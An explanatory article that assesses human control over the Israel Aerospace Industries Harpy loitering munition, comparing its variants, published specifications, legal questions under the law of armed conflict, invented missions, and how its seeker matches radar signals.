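# How human control frameworks grade the IAI Harpy anti-radiation loitering munition

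## What is the Harpy, and what does its user decide before launch?

The Harpy is a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned company, to destroy air-defence radars. A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that waits over an area and destroys itself in hitting a target. The Harpy's anti-radiation seeker detects radar emissions and guides the weapon to their source. A crew on land or on a ship programs the Harpy and launches it from a canister. It flies to an area the crew has chosen, circles there for hours if necessary, and dives on a radar whose signal matches one in its stored library, without anyone confirming the target first.

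That makes it unusual even among loitering munitions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, reports in its survey *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) that many current loitering munitions have an operator who must approve each strike. IAI advertises the absence of such an operator in its brochure *HARPY* (2025), calling the Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". Whether people keep adequate control over it therefore depends mainly on what they decide before launch.

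Most public information about the Harpy comes from IAI, through its own pages or through journalists it briefed. Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, compiled entries on 24 loitering munitions from brochures, press releases, news reports and social media. They warn that they neither used the weapons nor watched any tests, and cannot know which advertised functions armed forces have fielded.

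### Origins and buyers

IAI began work on the Harpy in the 1980s. It already made fire-and-forget missiles, which need no guidance from the crew after launch, but crews were not always certain where their targets were, according to Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*. A weapon that could wait near the likely location and strike when a radar began to transmit would solve this problem. Part of the design came from the South African firm Kentron, which sold IAI the plans for a loitering drone called the ARD-10. The Harpy first flew in 1989 and entered service in the early 1990s.

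IAI still advertises on its product page that a crew can launch the Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". This selling point worries people who assess human control.

Watts and Bode list China, India, South Korea and Turkey as users besides Israel, and Defense Update's *IAI Introduces New Loitering Weapons for Anti-Radiation, Precision strike* (2016) adds Chile. China bought its Harpys in 1994 for about $55 million and sent them back to Israel for an upgrade in 2004. The United States, worried about Taiwan and about its own forces in a war with China, demanded that Israel keep them, but Israel returned them in 2005 without the upgrade.

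*Loitering Munitions*, a promotional article from Naval News, puts IAI's deliveries since the 1980s in the thousands, but that figure covers the whole family of weapons, not just the Harpy. An order for "IAI loitering munitions" may not be for Harpys either. Fiorenza (2023) reported for the defence publisher Janes that Estonia placed such an order in 2023, for more than €100 million, and that the photographs IAI released with the news showed the Mini Harpy and the Harop.

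### Four weapons with similar names

The original Harpy, as FlightGlobal described it, flies to a preset area, circles until its sensor detects an emission, and dives on the source. Its successor, the Harpy NG (for New Generation), which IAI showed at the Singapore Airshow in February 2016, chooses its targets the same way. IAI announced that the NG had a seeker that reaches much lower frequencies and the airframe of the company's Harop, which gave it longer loitering time, more range and a higher ceiling. AIN's *New Loitering Munitions Feature in Growing IAI Portfolio* (2016) gave the same account from the show. Other reports said the seeker's coverage grew from 2–18 GHz to 0.8–18 GHz. Defense Update explained that the change was made because modern target-acquisition and fire-control radars had been moving to lower bands.

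The Harop looks much like the NG but carries a daylight and infrared camera in place of the radar seeker. A two-way data link connects it with an operator, who picks the target on the video picture and orders the attack. IAI calls this "human-in-the-loop" control in *HAROP* (2025) and adds that the operator can abort the attack. Watts and Bode quote analysts who say the Harop, like the Harpy, can home in on radars without human help, which conflicts with IAI's account. They also note that some people call the Harop the "Harpy 2". Either the conflicting accounts or the similar name can confuse reports about which weapon hit a target.

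The Mini Harpy, which IAI announced in 2019, is a smaller weapon with both a radar-homing seeker and a camera. It can attack a transmitting radar autonomously, while an operator guides it by camera to a silent target. Watts and Bode report that the seeker can also cue the camera, so that the operator sees the emitter before approving or refusing the attack. The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) describes operator control up to the last moment in both modes, whereas Watts and Bode describe it as part of the operator-guided mode. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists "Man in the Loop" among the highlights, and IAI's website offers fully autonomous operation "as an option".

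Published figures for these weapons disagree, and the NG's endurance matters most for questions of control. Ynetnews' *The missile that looks like a UAV*, from the week of the 2016 launch, gives about nine hours in the air, 40 per cent more than the previous model, which would put the original at a little under six and a half. Defense Update, covering the same show, gives a loitering time of about six hours. Ynetnews may be counting the whole flight and Defense Update only the time over the target area, though neither makes that distinction. Palladyne AI's *HARPY*, a sales page from an American company that markets the weapon, also gives nine hours. The Harop's published figures have changed too. FlightGlobal's *IAI's Harop ups the stakes on SEAD*, an older report, gives six hours and a 23 kg warhead.

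| Weapon | Range | Endurance | Warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Harpy | 200 km in general reference works | Just under 6.5 hours, worked back from Ynetnews | 15 kg in Defense Update; 32 kg in some reference works |
| Harpy NG | 200 km in the general Harpy entry of Watts and Bode, who cite IAI | About 9 hours in Ynetnews; about 6 hours' loitering in Defense Update | 15 kg in both |
| Mini Harpy | 100 km, from IAI | 1 hour in the brochure from IAI; at least 80 minutes on the website of IAI | 7 kg, from IAI |
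| Harop | 200 km in Watts and Bode, who cite IAI | 9 hours, from IAI; 6 hours in FlightGlobal | 15 kg in The Aviationist; 23 kg in FlightGlobal |

Nearly all of these numbers rest on the manufacturer's word, including those that reached print through a journalist. None comes from an independent trial.

### One sortie, from planning to impact

The Aviationist, which had IAI's help, gives the fullest account of how a Harpy flies, and other reports add details.

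People make nearly all their decisions about a Harpy attack during planning. They decide that an attack is worth making, mark out the loitering area, and choose when to launch and how many weapons to send. The Harpy also needs a library of radar signatures, which covers known air-defence systems, according to The Aviationist. This library supplies the target profile, the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target. Someone has to choose its entries, whether the launch crew or intelligence staff far away. According to Ynetnews, the operator of the Harpy NG can also program several attack scenarios, including a secondary target or a place to crash if the primary target is missing.

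When the crew launches the Harpy, a rocket booster pushes it out of its canister, its wings unfold and a piston engine takes over. Each launcher holds twelve Harpys, according to Ynetnews. A battery has three launchers and a command vehicle, so it could launch 36. In The Aviationist's account, launch is the last decision a person makes, though what the user can still see or stop afterwards is a separate question.

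The Harpy navigates by itself in transit. At the average speed of 120 km/h that Ynetnews gives, a 200 km flight takes an hour and forty minutes. Activation happens on arrival, after which the weapon may strike anything in its area that fits its target profile. The published sequence does not require anyone on the ground to send a signal to activate it.

The Harpy circles while its seeker scans for transmissions. When the seeker detects a signal, the onboard computer compares it with the library, and the Harpy attacks if there is a match or keeps circling if there isn't. According to Military Periscope's *Harpy lethal UAV*, a user can assign several Harpys to one area at the same time, each deploying autonomously.

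With a Harop, an operator would choose the target and the moment of attack at this point. With a Harpy, the comparison determines both, and calling this the machine's decision is shorthand. The computer applies a test that people set up hours earlier to a signal that no one on the user's side has examined. The test covers only the signal, not the radar's surroundings, and whether a civilian radar could pass it is a separate problem. The user has therefore chosen a place and a kind of target, but which radar is hit, and when, depends on what is transmitting.

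The dive can be vertical, which IAI emphasises because most air-defence systems have a blind spot directly overhead. If the radar stops transmitting during the dive, the weapon breaks off automatically and, according to Watts and Bode, returns to its loiter pattern. This is a safeguard against hitting something after the signal has gone, but the enemy's radar crew triggers it, not the user. It also serves a tactical purpose, because a radar crew that switches off to survive can no longer see approaching aircraft. This is why air forces speak of suppressing air defences as well as destroying them.

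If no suitable target appears, the NG switches to the secondary target or flies to the crash area. A person chose both before launch, and the software determines when to use them.

### Combat record

IAI claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" for the Harpy but names no operation. Its brochure for the Harop makes the same claim in the same words, and there is evidence that the Harop has been used in combat. Watts and Bode's catalogue records that Azerbaijan reportedly used it against Armenian forces in 2016. An Armenian defence ministry spokesman said at the time that one had struck a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven. Azerbaijan used the Harop again in the 2020 war to destroy air-defence systems. The catalogue's entry for the Harpy lists no combat use.

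Reports from the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan need particular care because India has bought both the Harpy and the Harop. Reports name the Harop among the Israeli-made drones that India sent against military sites in several Pakistani cities, including Lahore and Karachi. Pakistan says its forces destroyed most of these drones. None of this is evidence of a Harpy strike. The Harpy NG uses the Harop's airframe, so wreckage of the two can look alike, and the Harop's nickname, "Harpy 2", can cause confusion in print. A headline about a Harpy would need firmer support, such as a recovered seeker or an official statement of the type.

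The only evidence so far of the Harpy's combat record is its manufacturer's claim. Without documented strikes, outsiders cannot check how often the signal comparison has picked the wrong emitter, so any judgement of the weapon has to rest on its design and intended use.

### Autonomous weapons, human control and the law

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have argued over the definition for more than ten years, and no treaty sets one. As IAI describes the two weapons, the Harpy meets the definition given here, but the Harop does not, because its operator picks the target.

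The NGO Article 36 made a second term, meaningful human control, central to the debate. This standard requires people to keep real and not merely nominal control over attacks. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing why it came on, has nominal control. There is much less agreement on what real control requires. The standard could require a human to choose each target, or only set tight limits on where, for how long and against what a weapon may strike.

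Regardless of that debate, the law of armed conflict applies to the Harpy as to any other weapon. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out the three rules that matter most. Israel and India have not joined the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards the rules as customary law, which binds every state.

Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. An air-defence radar is a military objective by nature, meaning that its inherent character makes it a lawful target. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian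 harm low, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive.

These rules are addressed to people, who have to apply them to each strike. An operator watching video can apply them to the scene on the screen, but the user of a Harpy has to apply them before launch, without knowing exactly where or when the strike will happen. That can be easy or nearly impossible, depending on how much the user knows about the area and how long that knowledge stays accurate.

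### Three invented missions

Grading the Harpy therefore requires a specific use. Missions A, B and C are invented, and the published frameworks do not mention them. Any grade for one of them is derived by applying a framework's text, and is not an assessor's published verdict on the Harpy itself. All three missions assume the Harpy NG, a correctly loaded library of enemy air-defence radars, and no operator choosing targets after launch.

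In mission A, the target is a single air-defence radar at a fixed site. The Harpy searches an uninhabited area of 10 by 10 km for 30 minutes. This is deliberate targeting, because the user has identified and mapped the target beforehand. The only things the user doesn't know at launch are exactly when the weapon will strike and whether the radar will be transmitting at all.

Mission B is dynamic targeting, in which the targets appear during the mission. The user expects mobile air-defence radars somewhere in a thinly populated area of 50 by 50 km and lets the Harpy search it for six hours. The area is 25 times as large as in mission A, and the search is twelve times as long. Six hours is within the published endurance, because a nine-hour flight with an outward leg of 200 km would leave more than seven hours over the area. At launch, the user does not know where any of the radars will be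 when they transmit, or who will be near them.

Mission C has the same targets, area and six-hour duration as mission B, but a city, an airport and a port lie inside the boundary. The weapon's programming, including its library, is identical in both missions, so any difference in how a framework grades them is due only to the surroundings.

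## What do hours of loitering and a wide search area take away from the user?

The user of a Harpy knows what kind of signal will make it dive, but usually not which radar will send that signal, where the radar will be, or when it will transmit. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, treats this as the core problem with autonomous weapons in general. The environment triggers the weapon, so the target, time and place are not yet fixed when the user activates it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official and the author of *Army of None*, makes the same point about the Harpy in a passage quoted by CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank. The person launching it decides to destroy any enemy radars "within a general area in space and time", and the weapon's software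 selects which one to attack.

A user cannot weigh the expected harm to civilians against the value of a radar without some idea of who will be near it. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a house that stops being a military objective once enemy soldiers leave. Air-defence radars rarely change status like that, but their surroundings do change. A mobile radar may park beside a clinic, or a family may camp beside the radar. On this account, an attack is lawful only if the user's planning assumptions remain valid, which becomes less likely the longer the munition loiters.

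*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) treats control over any projectile as dependent on the time between a decision and its outcome, and on whatever might intervene. In the paper's example, nobody controls an arrow in flight if it has stabilisers that correct its course, but the arrow still carries out the archer's intent. The paper puts loitering munitions that fly to a human-selected target in the same category. A Harop fits that description, as does a Harpy in mission A, where the user has one radar in mind. In missions B and C, the user's intent covers a class of radars, some of which may not have arrived yet.

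Bode and Watts (2023) raise a similar worry in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, based on their survey of existing weapons. Longer range, more time in the air and targeting by sensor together appear to make it harder to foresee where, when and against whom a weapon will use force. They think this may leave human control "more nominal than meaningful".

### Minutes for HARM, hours for the Harpy

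The Harpy is usually compared with HARM, the American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, which also homes in on radar emissions. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*, which draws on Scharre's book, reports that HARM detonates about four and a half minutes after launch and has a range of about 55 miles (90 km), while the Harpy can search for two and a half hours.

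CNAS and C4ISRNET's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war* also give two and a half hours, but the figure comes from Scharre each time, so this is one source rather than three. It is well below the endurance figures for the original Harpy and the NG. Scharre may mean an older model, or only the time over the target area, so the table shows his figure beside the longer ones. The Harpy's distances here are calculated from the average speed of 120 km/h that Ynetnews gives for the NG.

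| Weapon and period | Time | Multiple of HARM's time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, launch to detonation | 4.5 minutes | 1 | 90 km |
| Harpy, Scharre's search time | 2.5 hours | 33 | 300 km |
| Harpy NG, search in missions B and C | 6 hours | 80 | 720 km |
| Harpy NG, longest published flight | 9 hours | 120 | 1,080 km |

The area a Harpy can search depends on its seeker's range, which IAI's brochure does not give. ArmsNet, an unofficial equipment site, gives 25 km for the ASN-301, a Chinese copy of the Harpy. If the Harpy's seeker has the same range, it would cover a strip 50 km wide, or 36,000 square kilometres in six hours of straight flight. Mission B confines that flight to 2,500 square kilometres, so the seeker would cover the same ground about 14 times.

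With the same assumed reach, HARM would sweep about 4,500 square kilometres on its way to the target, more than the whole of mission B, though its real coverage is probably smaller because it flies fast towards one place. Area alone therefore does not separate the two weapons. HARM passes only once, so a radar escapes if it is silent at that moment or still on a lorry 30 km away. The Harpy will still be there when the lorry arrives, and other people may have arrived by then too.

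The seeker's assumed reach extends beyond the orbit area, so the Harpy might also attack radars outside it. The Aviationist describes a pre-defined area in which the Harpy orbits, but does not say whether the weapon ignores a matching radar outside that area. In mission A, the area is a box only 10 km across, and the seeker would pick up signals 25 km beyond every edge. If the Harpy dived on any matching radar it detected, the ground at risk would be about 3,100 square kilometres instead of 100. Missions A, B and C assume that the Harpy attacks only inside the box. A real user would want the manufacturer to confirm this before relying on it.

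HARM's advantage over the Harpy is that little can change during its four and a half minutes of flight. An attack with it is no easier to stop. Lipton (2023) reports in *From Land Mines to Drones, Tech Has Driven Fears About Autonomous Arms* that crews generally cannot recall a homing munition once they have fired it, and quotes Scharre's comparison with a police dog sent after a suspect. Even a cruise missile, which flies for about 90 minutes according to C4ISRNET, spends that time heading for a target area its user has already picked, without stopping to search.

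Most armed forces have not adopted weapons like the Harpy, although the technology is decades old. This might reflect unease about control or simply a lack of demand. CNAS's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) identified the Harpy as the only weapon then in use that loitered over a wide area and attacked what it found. Copies have since appeared, including Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which Watts and Bode list with a range of 1,000 km and five hours' endurance. It can reportedly loiter for more than 500 km of flight after losing a radar's signal, in case the radar comes back on.

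### How quickly planning knowledge goes out of date

A small calculation illustrates the effect of time. Suppose the planner has made a set of assumptions about the area, for instance that no civilians are near any likely radar site. Suppose also that these assumptions fail at a constant rate of 0.1 per hour, a number invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The chance that the assumptions fail in a very short slice of time is the rate, 0.1 per hour, multiplied by the length of the slice, or about one in 600 for a minute. The assumptions hold for t hours only if they hold through every slice, so the chances of holding through each slice multiply together. As the slices get shorter, the product approaches exp(-0.1t).

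| Time since the assumptions were last checked | Chance that they still hold |
|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes (HARM's flight) | 99% |
| 30 minutes (mission A's search) | 95% |
| 6 hours (missions B and C) | 55% |
| 9 hours (the longest published flight) | 41% |

The same calculation can include area. Suppose that the rate of 0.1 per hour applies separately to each block of 100 square kilometres, and that what happens in one block has no effect on the others. Mission A has one block, so its chance stays at 95 per cent. Mission B has 25 blocks, which raises the combined rate to 2.5 per hour. The chance that the assumptions still hold in every block is then about 29 per cent after half an hour and practically zero after six hours.

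That is less serious than it sounds, because a strike happens in one place, and a change 40 km away does no harm to anyone near the radar. For the block that is struck, the chance of a change after six hours is still 55 per cent. But nobody knows at launch which block that will be. In mission A a planner could watch one site closely, while in mission B the same assurance would require checking 25 blocks, and the effort would grow with the search area.

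The model leaves out a good deal, and some omissions make it too optimistic. Time should be counted from when someone last looked at the area, which is before launch. Adding the hour and forty minutes of a 200 km outward flight to mission A's half-hour search cuts its 95 per cent to 81. When the search is short, the outward flight can reduce certainty more than the search does.

Others make the estimate too pessimistic. The 55 per cent is for a strike at the end of the six hours. If the strike is equally likely at any moment in the window, the average is about 75 per cent. The formula also treats the failure of an assumption as permanent, but a bus that stops near a radar will usually drive on. A failure does not make a strike unlawful. One farmer in a field and a crowded ferry terminal would each break an assumption that nobody is nearby, but they would weigh very differently in a proportionality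 judgement.

The constant rate is the model's least realistic assumption. In mission C, the streets, the airport and the port are busier at 8 a.m. than at 3 a.m., and a planner who knows the timetable can pick the quieter hours. A radar crew may switch on because aircraft are approaching, just as sirens send civilians running for shelter, or it may set up near civilians on purpose. In either case, the time of the strike is related to who is nearby, but the model treats the two as unrelated. The percentages therefore should not be quoted as if they described a real mission.

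### When does the attack begin?

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary". This definition is harder to apply to a loitering munition than to a bomb, because the munition may circle for six hours with its seeker on without finding a target. Lawyers disagree about whether such an attack starts when the user activates the weapon or when the weapon selects a target.

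Boulanin and colleagues favour activation as the start of the attack. They argue that any person or object in the area that fits the target profile is "directly endangered" from then on, even if the sensor has not detected it yet. They take the phrase from a 1982 survey by the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, whose members generally felt that a mine amounts to an attack whenever it directly endangers someone. The analogy suits the Harpy because its target also triggers it, though the Harpy runs out of fuel within hours and a mine can last for years.

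On the rival reading, the attack begins only when the weapon detects or selects a person or object. One objection is that an act can qualify as an attack even if its consequences never come about, a point for which Boulanin and colleagues cite the legal scholars Boothby, Sassòli and Geiss. If so, there is less reason to wait for the software to find a match before calling the operation an attack.

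If the attack in mission B legally begins at activation, the user has launched one attack that covers 2,500 square kilometres and lasts up to six hours. The user has to judge beforehand what harm to expect wherever in that area a radar might transmit, at any time during the attack. The duty to call off an unlawful attack also lasts throughout, whether or not anyone can contact the weapon. Each extra hour makes the attack harder to justify, which gives the user a reason to shorten the search or reduce its area.

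If the attack begins at target selection, most of the six hours are not part of it. The attack lasts about as long as the dive, and the relevant facts are those around one radar at that moment. They are more recent and specific than anything the planner had, but nobody on the user's side is examining them. On this reading, the last person to make a decision did so before the attack began.

This need not leave a gap in the law, because the duty to take precautions falls on those who plan and decide on attacks as well as those who carry them out, and planning comes first on either reading. Parties to a conflict must also take constant care to spare civilians throughout their operations. Still, the selection reading makes it seem that nothing of legal significance happens during the hours of waiting. Under that reading, a group of Harpys sent to one area would also count as a series of separate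 attacks, so a user might judge the harm from each without considering the total.

The activation reading seems the better fit for a weapon that its user may be unable to stop, because it puts the legal judgement closer to the last moment a person can act on it. It does not fit the Harpy exactly, because the last human decision is the launch, which may come more than an hour and a half before activation. The user therefore has to foresee conditions during both the flight and the search.

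### Can anyone watch, veto or recall a Harpy?

Whether an operator can do any of these things depends on the version. IAI's material gives no sign that an operator can with the original Harpy or the NG. IAI's *MSL HAROP Brochure* (2025) and *MSL Mini HARPY Brochure* (2025) both list an option to abort. The Harpy brochure, issued in the same month, lists "Fire and Forget" and doesn't mention an abort option. An omission from a short brochure proves little on its own, but IAI advertises an abort function on the other two weapons and would presumably mention it for the Harpy if it had one.

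The Aviationist reports that the Harpy and Harop share a ground control shelter. A Harop operator uses it to check each weapon's position and status periodically during flight, but the report describes no such checks for the Harpy. The shared shelter therefore doesn't establish whether a user can monitor the Harpy after launch.

FlightGlobal reported that IAI was developing a Harpy with a data link and a second, electro-optical sensor. A ground station or an aircraft would continuously update a "squadron" of them on possible targets and set the order of attack. FlightGlobal separately reported that China had signed a $100 million deal for a version whose operator could assign the weapon to a specific emitter. That deal does not match the $55 million purchase of 1994, so it is uncertain whether China ever received Harpys with the link.

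An operator who could assign a Harpy to one emitter would regain much of what loitering takes away, because the operator would know which radar the weapon was going to hit. However, neither report mentions a veto or a recall, and a link that can assign targets may not be able to cancel them. The camera and data link also resemble the Harop's, and the project may have become that weapon. Flight International's *Israel special* describes the Harop as an improved Harpy with a satellite link and says the older Harpy remained on offer as the baseline.

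One source, StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016), contradicts IAI by claiming that a Harpy operator can use onboard video cameras to guide it to a target that is not transmitting. It also gives the weapon a 23 kg warhead. Published descriptions of the Harop include both cameras and a 23 kg warhead, so StrategyPage has probably confused the two weapons, and its claim is weak evidence against IAI's descriptions.

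| Version | Can an operator choose the target in flight? | Can an operator stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Original Harpy and Harpy NG | Not according to IAI; yes according to StrategyPage | No published sign of it |
| Harpy with data link | Yes, in FlightGlobal | Not reported |
| Mini Harpy | Yes, when using the camera | Yes in both modes in The Aviationist; only in the operator-guided mode in Watts and Bode |

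Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether armed forces have fielded weapons such as the Harpy in an autonomous mode. But if a Harpy has no data link, it is hard to see what other mode its user could choose after launch.

### What happens if no target appears?

Sources also disagree about how a Harpy's flight can end. Ynetnews describes a secondary target or crash area, while *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) states that a Harpy can return to base for reuse.

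The Aviationist gives good reason to doubt that the weapon can return. Neither the Harpy nor the Harop is built for recovery, because landing gear or a parachute would have added weight, cost and complexity and made the weapon fly worse. IAI fitted simple external landing gear only during testing, to recover its prototypes. IAI helped with the article, so this account is close to a manufacturer's statement.

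The claim about reuse may have begun with the Harop. According to DIMSE, a database of Israeli arms exports, the Harop flies home and lands if it does not engage a target. But Popular Science's *Watch This Drone Turn Into A Missile* mentions landing gear and a second launch only as possibilities for future versions, so reuse is doubtful even for the Harop.

Another common claim is that the Harpy destroys itself when its fuel runs out. This could be a loose description of the programmed crash, since diving into the ground also destroys the weapon. But the difference matters to people below, because the user picks the site of a programmed crash, while a weapon that blew itself up when it ran out of fuel would drop its wreckage wherever it happened to be. The programmed crash is better supported for the NG, while the original Harpy's behaviour is less certain.

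A secondary target adds risk because the NG turns to it only after failing to find the primary one, possibly at the end of a long flight, when the user's information about the secondary target may be nearly nine hours old. Ynetnews does not say whether the secondary target must be a transmitting radar or can be a fixed location. If it is a fixed location, the NG would not even check that something is transmitting.

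### Do fuel, boundaries and surveillance make up for it?

Defenders of such weapons can reply that the uncertainty has limits, and that a person who sets those limits is in control. Much of this argument appears in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015). Horowitz and Scharre point out that nobody could call back a thrown rock, and that commanders have lacked a perfect live view of the target area since at least the catapult. A standard that required both recall and a perfect live view would rule out weapons that few people object to. They argue that a fire-and-forget weapon can be under effective control if trained operators understand its limits and how it will behave in a given environment, and that restrictions on time and area help.

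The argument shows that the lack of a recall button is not enough to condemn the Harpy, since HARM has none either. But the precedents involve short flights or known targets. A rock lands within seconds, and a pilot who bombs a fixed site relies on colleagues who have already studied it. The weapons in Horowitz and Scharre's examples that stay switched on for long periods are defensive systems, which at least 30 countries use to shoot down incoming rockets, missiles and aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre count live human supervision, with the ability to turn the system off, as part of how people control these systems. By IAI's description, the original Harpy and the NG search for a long time and have no off switch.

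Their argument also requires people to have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. Whether a Harpy user has enough information depends on how much of it each proposed limit preserves.

Fuel limits the search to nine hours, which rules out the searches of days, months or years that C4ISRNET raises as a future possibility. But under the assumed rate of 0.1, the planner's assumptions are more likely than not to have failed by then. The designer chooses the fuel capacity, so a user who wants to search for only 30 minutes needs a way to end the search early. Neither IAI's brochure nor the accounts in The Aviationist and Ynetnews mention a timer, but Mission A assumes the user can set one.

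Programmed boundaries help more, because the user chooses them. They can keep a Harpy away from a city, provided that the weapon navigates accurately and ignores emitters outside the boundary. Boulanin and colleagues include limits on time and space among their control measures, and Bode and Watts want states to impose them on loitering munitions. However, a boundary cannot stop conditions inside it from changing. It works well around an uninhabited desert site, where few people are likely to arrive, but less well around mission C's city, where conditions keep changing.

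Outside surveillance is very useful before launch because it shortens the time since someone last checked the assumptions, and it might persuade the user to wait or to draw a smaller search box. A drone or satellite could keep watching the area for the whole six hours, but after launch its value depends on the data link to the munition. Suppose that in the third hour of mission B a surveillance drone shows a column of refugees stopping beside a radar that has not yet switched on. The operator of a Mini Harpy could abort the attack. The user of a Harpy NG would have a duty to call it off but, if IAI's description is complete, no means of doing so, and the attack would go ahead if the radar switched on.

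A user who expects to need information during the flight can still take precautions before launch. These include the choice of weapon, so a commander who also has Harops or Mini Harpys would need a good reason to send a Harpy, which nobody can stop after launch.

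## Is a radar signal enough to identify a lawful target?

If nobody can stop a Harpy after launch, the user has to assume that a matching signal comes from a lawful target. A match is good evidence that a certain type of radar is transmitting, but whether that radar is a lawful target also depends on facts that the signal does not reveal.

### How the seeker compares signals

A radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes. An anti-radiation seeker picks up the pulses directly and measures features such as their frequency, their length and the pulse repetition frequency, which is the number of pulses per second. Many radars also vary their pulses in a regular pattern, and if the antenna rotates, the seeker receives a burst each time the beam sweeps past.

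Each entry in the library lists the signal values expected from one type of radar. Suppose an entry covers frequencies of 5.4 to 5.6 GHz, pulses of one to two microseconds, and 900 to 1,100 pulses per second. A signal at 5.5 GHz with 1,000 pulses per second, each lasting 1.5 microseconds, would match, but the same signal with 300 pulses per second would not. These numbers are invented, and IAI does not publish which features the Harpy compares or how closely they must match.

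Some of these features depend on the radar's job. A simple pulse radar waits for an echo to return before sending the next pulse, so that it can tell which pulse the echo came from. The longest range it can measure unambiguously is the speed of light divided by twice the pulse repetition frequency, which is 150 km at 1,000 pulses per second and 500 km at 300. Radars that look for distant aircraft therefore tend to send fewer pulses per second, whether they are civil or military. Pulse rate helps a seeker distinguish an airport radar from a fire-control radar, which tracks one aircraft closely to guide a missile, but it helps much less in distinguishing a civil radar from a military one when both search the sky at long range.

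Identifying a radar by its signal doesn't need machine learning. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) describes loitering weapons that target radars by a pre-programmed signature, and notes that existing autonomous weapons generally run on simple, rule-based software. It distinguishes narrow predictability, which is knowing how a system does its task, from broad predictability, which is knowing what will result. The Harpy should be predictable in the narrow sense, since an engineer can read its library of radar signatures and work out which signals would match. Predicting the result is harder because it also depends on which radars happen to be transmitting.

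Whoever writes the library has to decide how wide to make each range of values. Armed forces often reserve some radar modes for wartime so that an enemy cannot record them beforehand. A wider range would catch more of those modes but would also match more radars of other types.

Sources disagree about whether the Harpy attacks a radar that is not in its database. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, writes that the Harpy checks its database to see whether a radar is friendly, and attacks if it isn't. On that account, it would attack a fishing boat whose radar is not in the database. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, follows the manufacturer's description, in which the database holds known hostile systems, so the Harpy would ignore the boat. Sari's account has better support, because Sharkey cites no source for his and The Aviationist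 also describes a library of known air-defence systems.

### The case for radars as a target class

Much of the worry about autonomous weapons concerns people as targets. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the example of distinguishing a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, which requires understanding the person's intentions. Air-defence radars do not pose that problem because they are a narrow class of objects with measurable signals that do not depend on anyone's state of mind.

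ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) lists radars, with missiles and warships, among the military objectives by nature that armed forces already attack with autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2022) has proposed limiting such weapons to military objectives by nature. But its 2025 paper adds that existing attacks have generally taken place where civilians are "absent or excluded", and often under human supervision. The type of target is therefore only one of the things that have made existing uses tolerable.

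Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, gives the most detailed legal argument about the Harpy by name. He asks who performs the duty to verify a target, and divides it into four parts:

- gathering information about the target
- assessing how reliable that information is
- deciding whether the target is legally a military objective
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the other tests

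Before a Harpy is launched, people complete the legal classification by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and setting how certain a match must be. The weapon gathers some of the information, assesses the signal's reliability and confirms the particular target.

Sari considers this a modest delegation and puts the Harpy at the "conservative end" of automation for two reasons. It strikes as soon as it confirms a match, so it doesn't have to keep track of a chosen target over time. It also confirms the target by the hostile emission, the feature that defines the target class. He compares it with a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael that recognises targets in camera images. That weapon relies on learned visual features, which stand in for the legally relevant ones and may match them poorly.

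The comparison favours the Harpy, but a signal is also a stand-in for a hostile radar, because it identifies the radar's type but not its owner. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both entered their war with the Soviet-designed S-300 air-defence system. In such a war, a library entry for the S-300's radar would match both sides' radars unless the seeker could measure a difference between them.

A radar's military nature also meets only half of the legal test. Under Additional Protocol I, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An air-defence radar nearly always meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on what is happening when the Harpy dives.

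### Civilian radars on the same frequencies

Airports, ships and weather services run radars too, mostly in bands that international agreements reserve for such uses. The table compares approximate civil frequencies with the published coverage of the two Harpy seekers.

| Civil radar | Usual frequencies | Original Harpy, 2–18 GHz | Harpy NG, 0.8–18 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range air traffic | 1.2–1.4 GHz | Outside | Inside |
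| Airport approach | 2.7–2.9 GHz | Inside | Inside |
| Weather | 2.7–3.0, 5.6–5.7 or 9.3–9.5 GHz | Inside | Inside |
| Marine | 2.9–3.1 or 9.3–9.5 GHz | Inside | Inside |

The wider coverage of the NG brought long-range air traffic radars within the seeker's reach.

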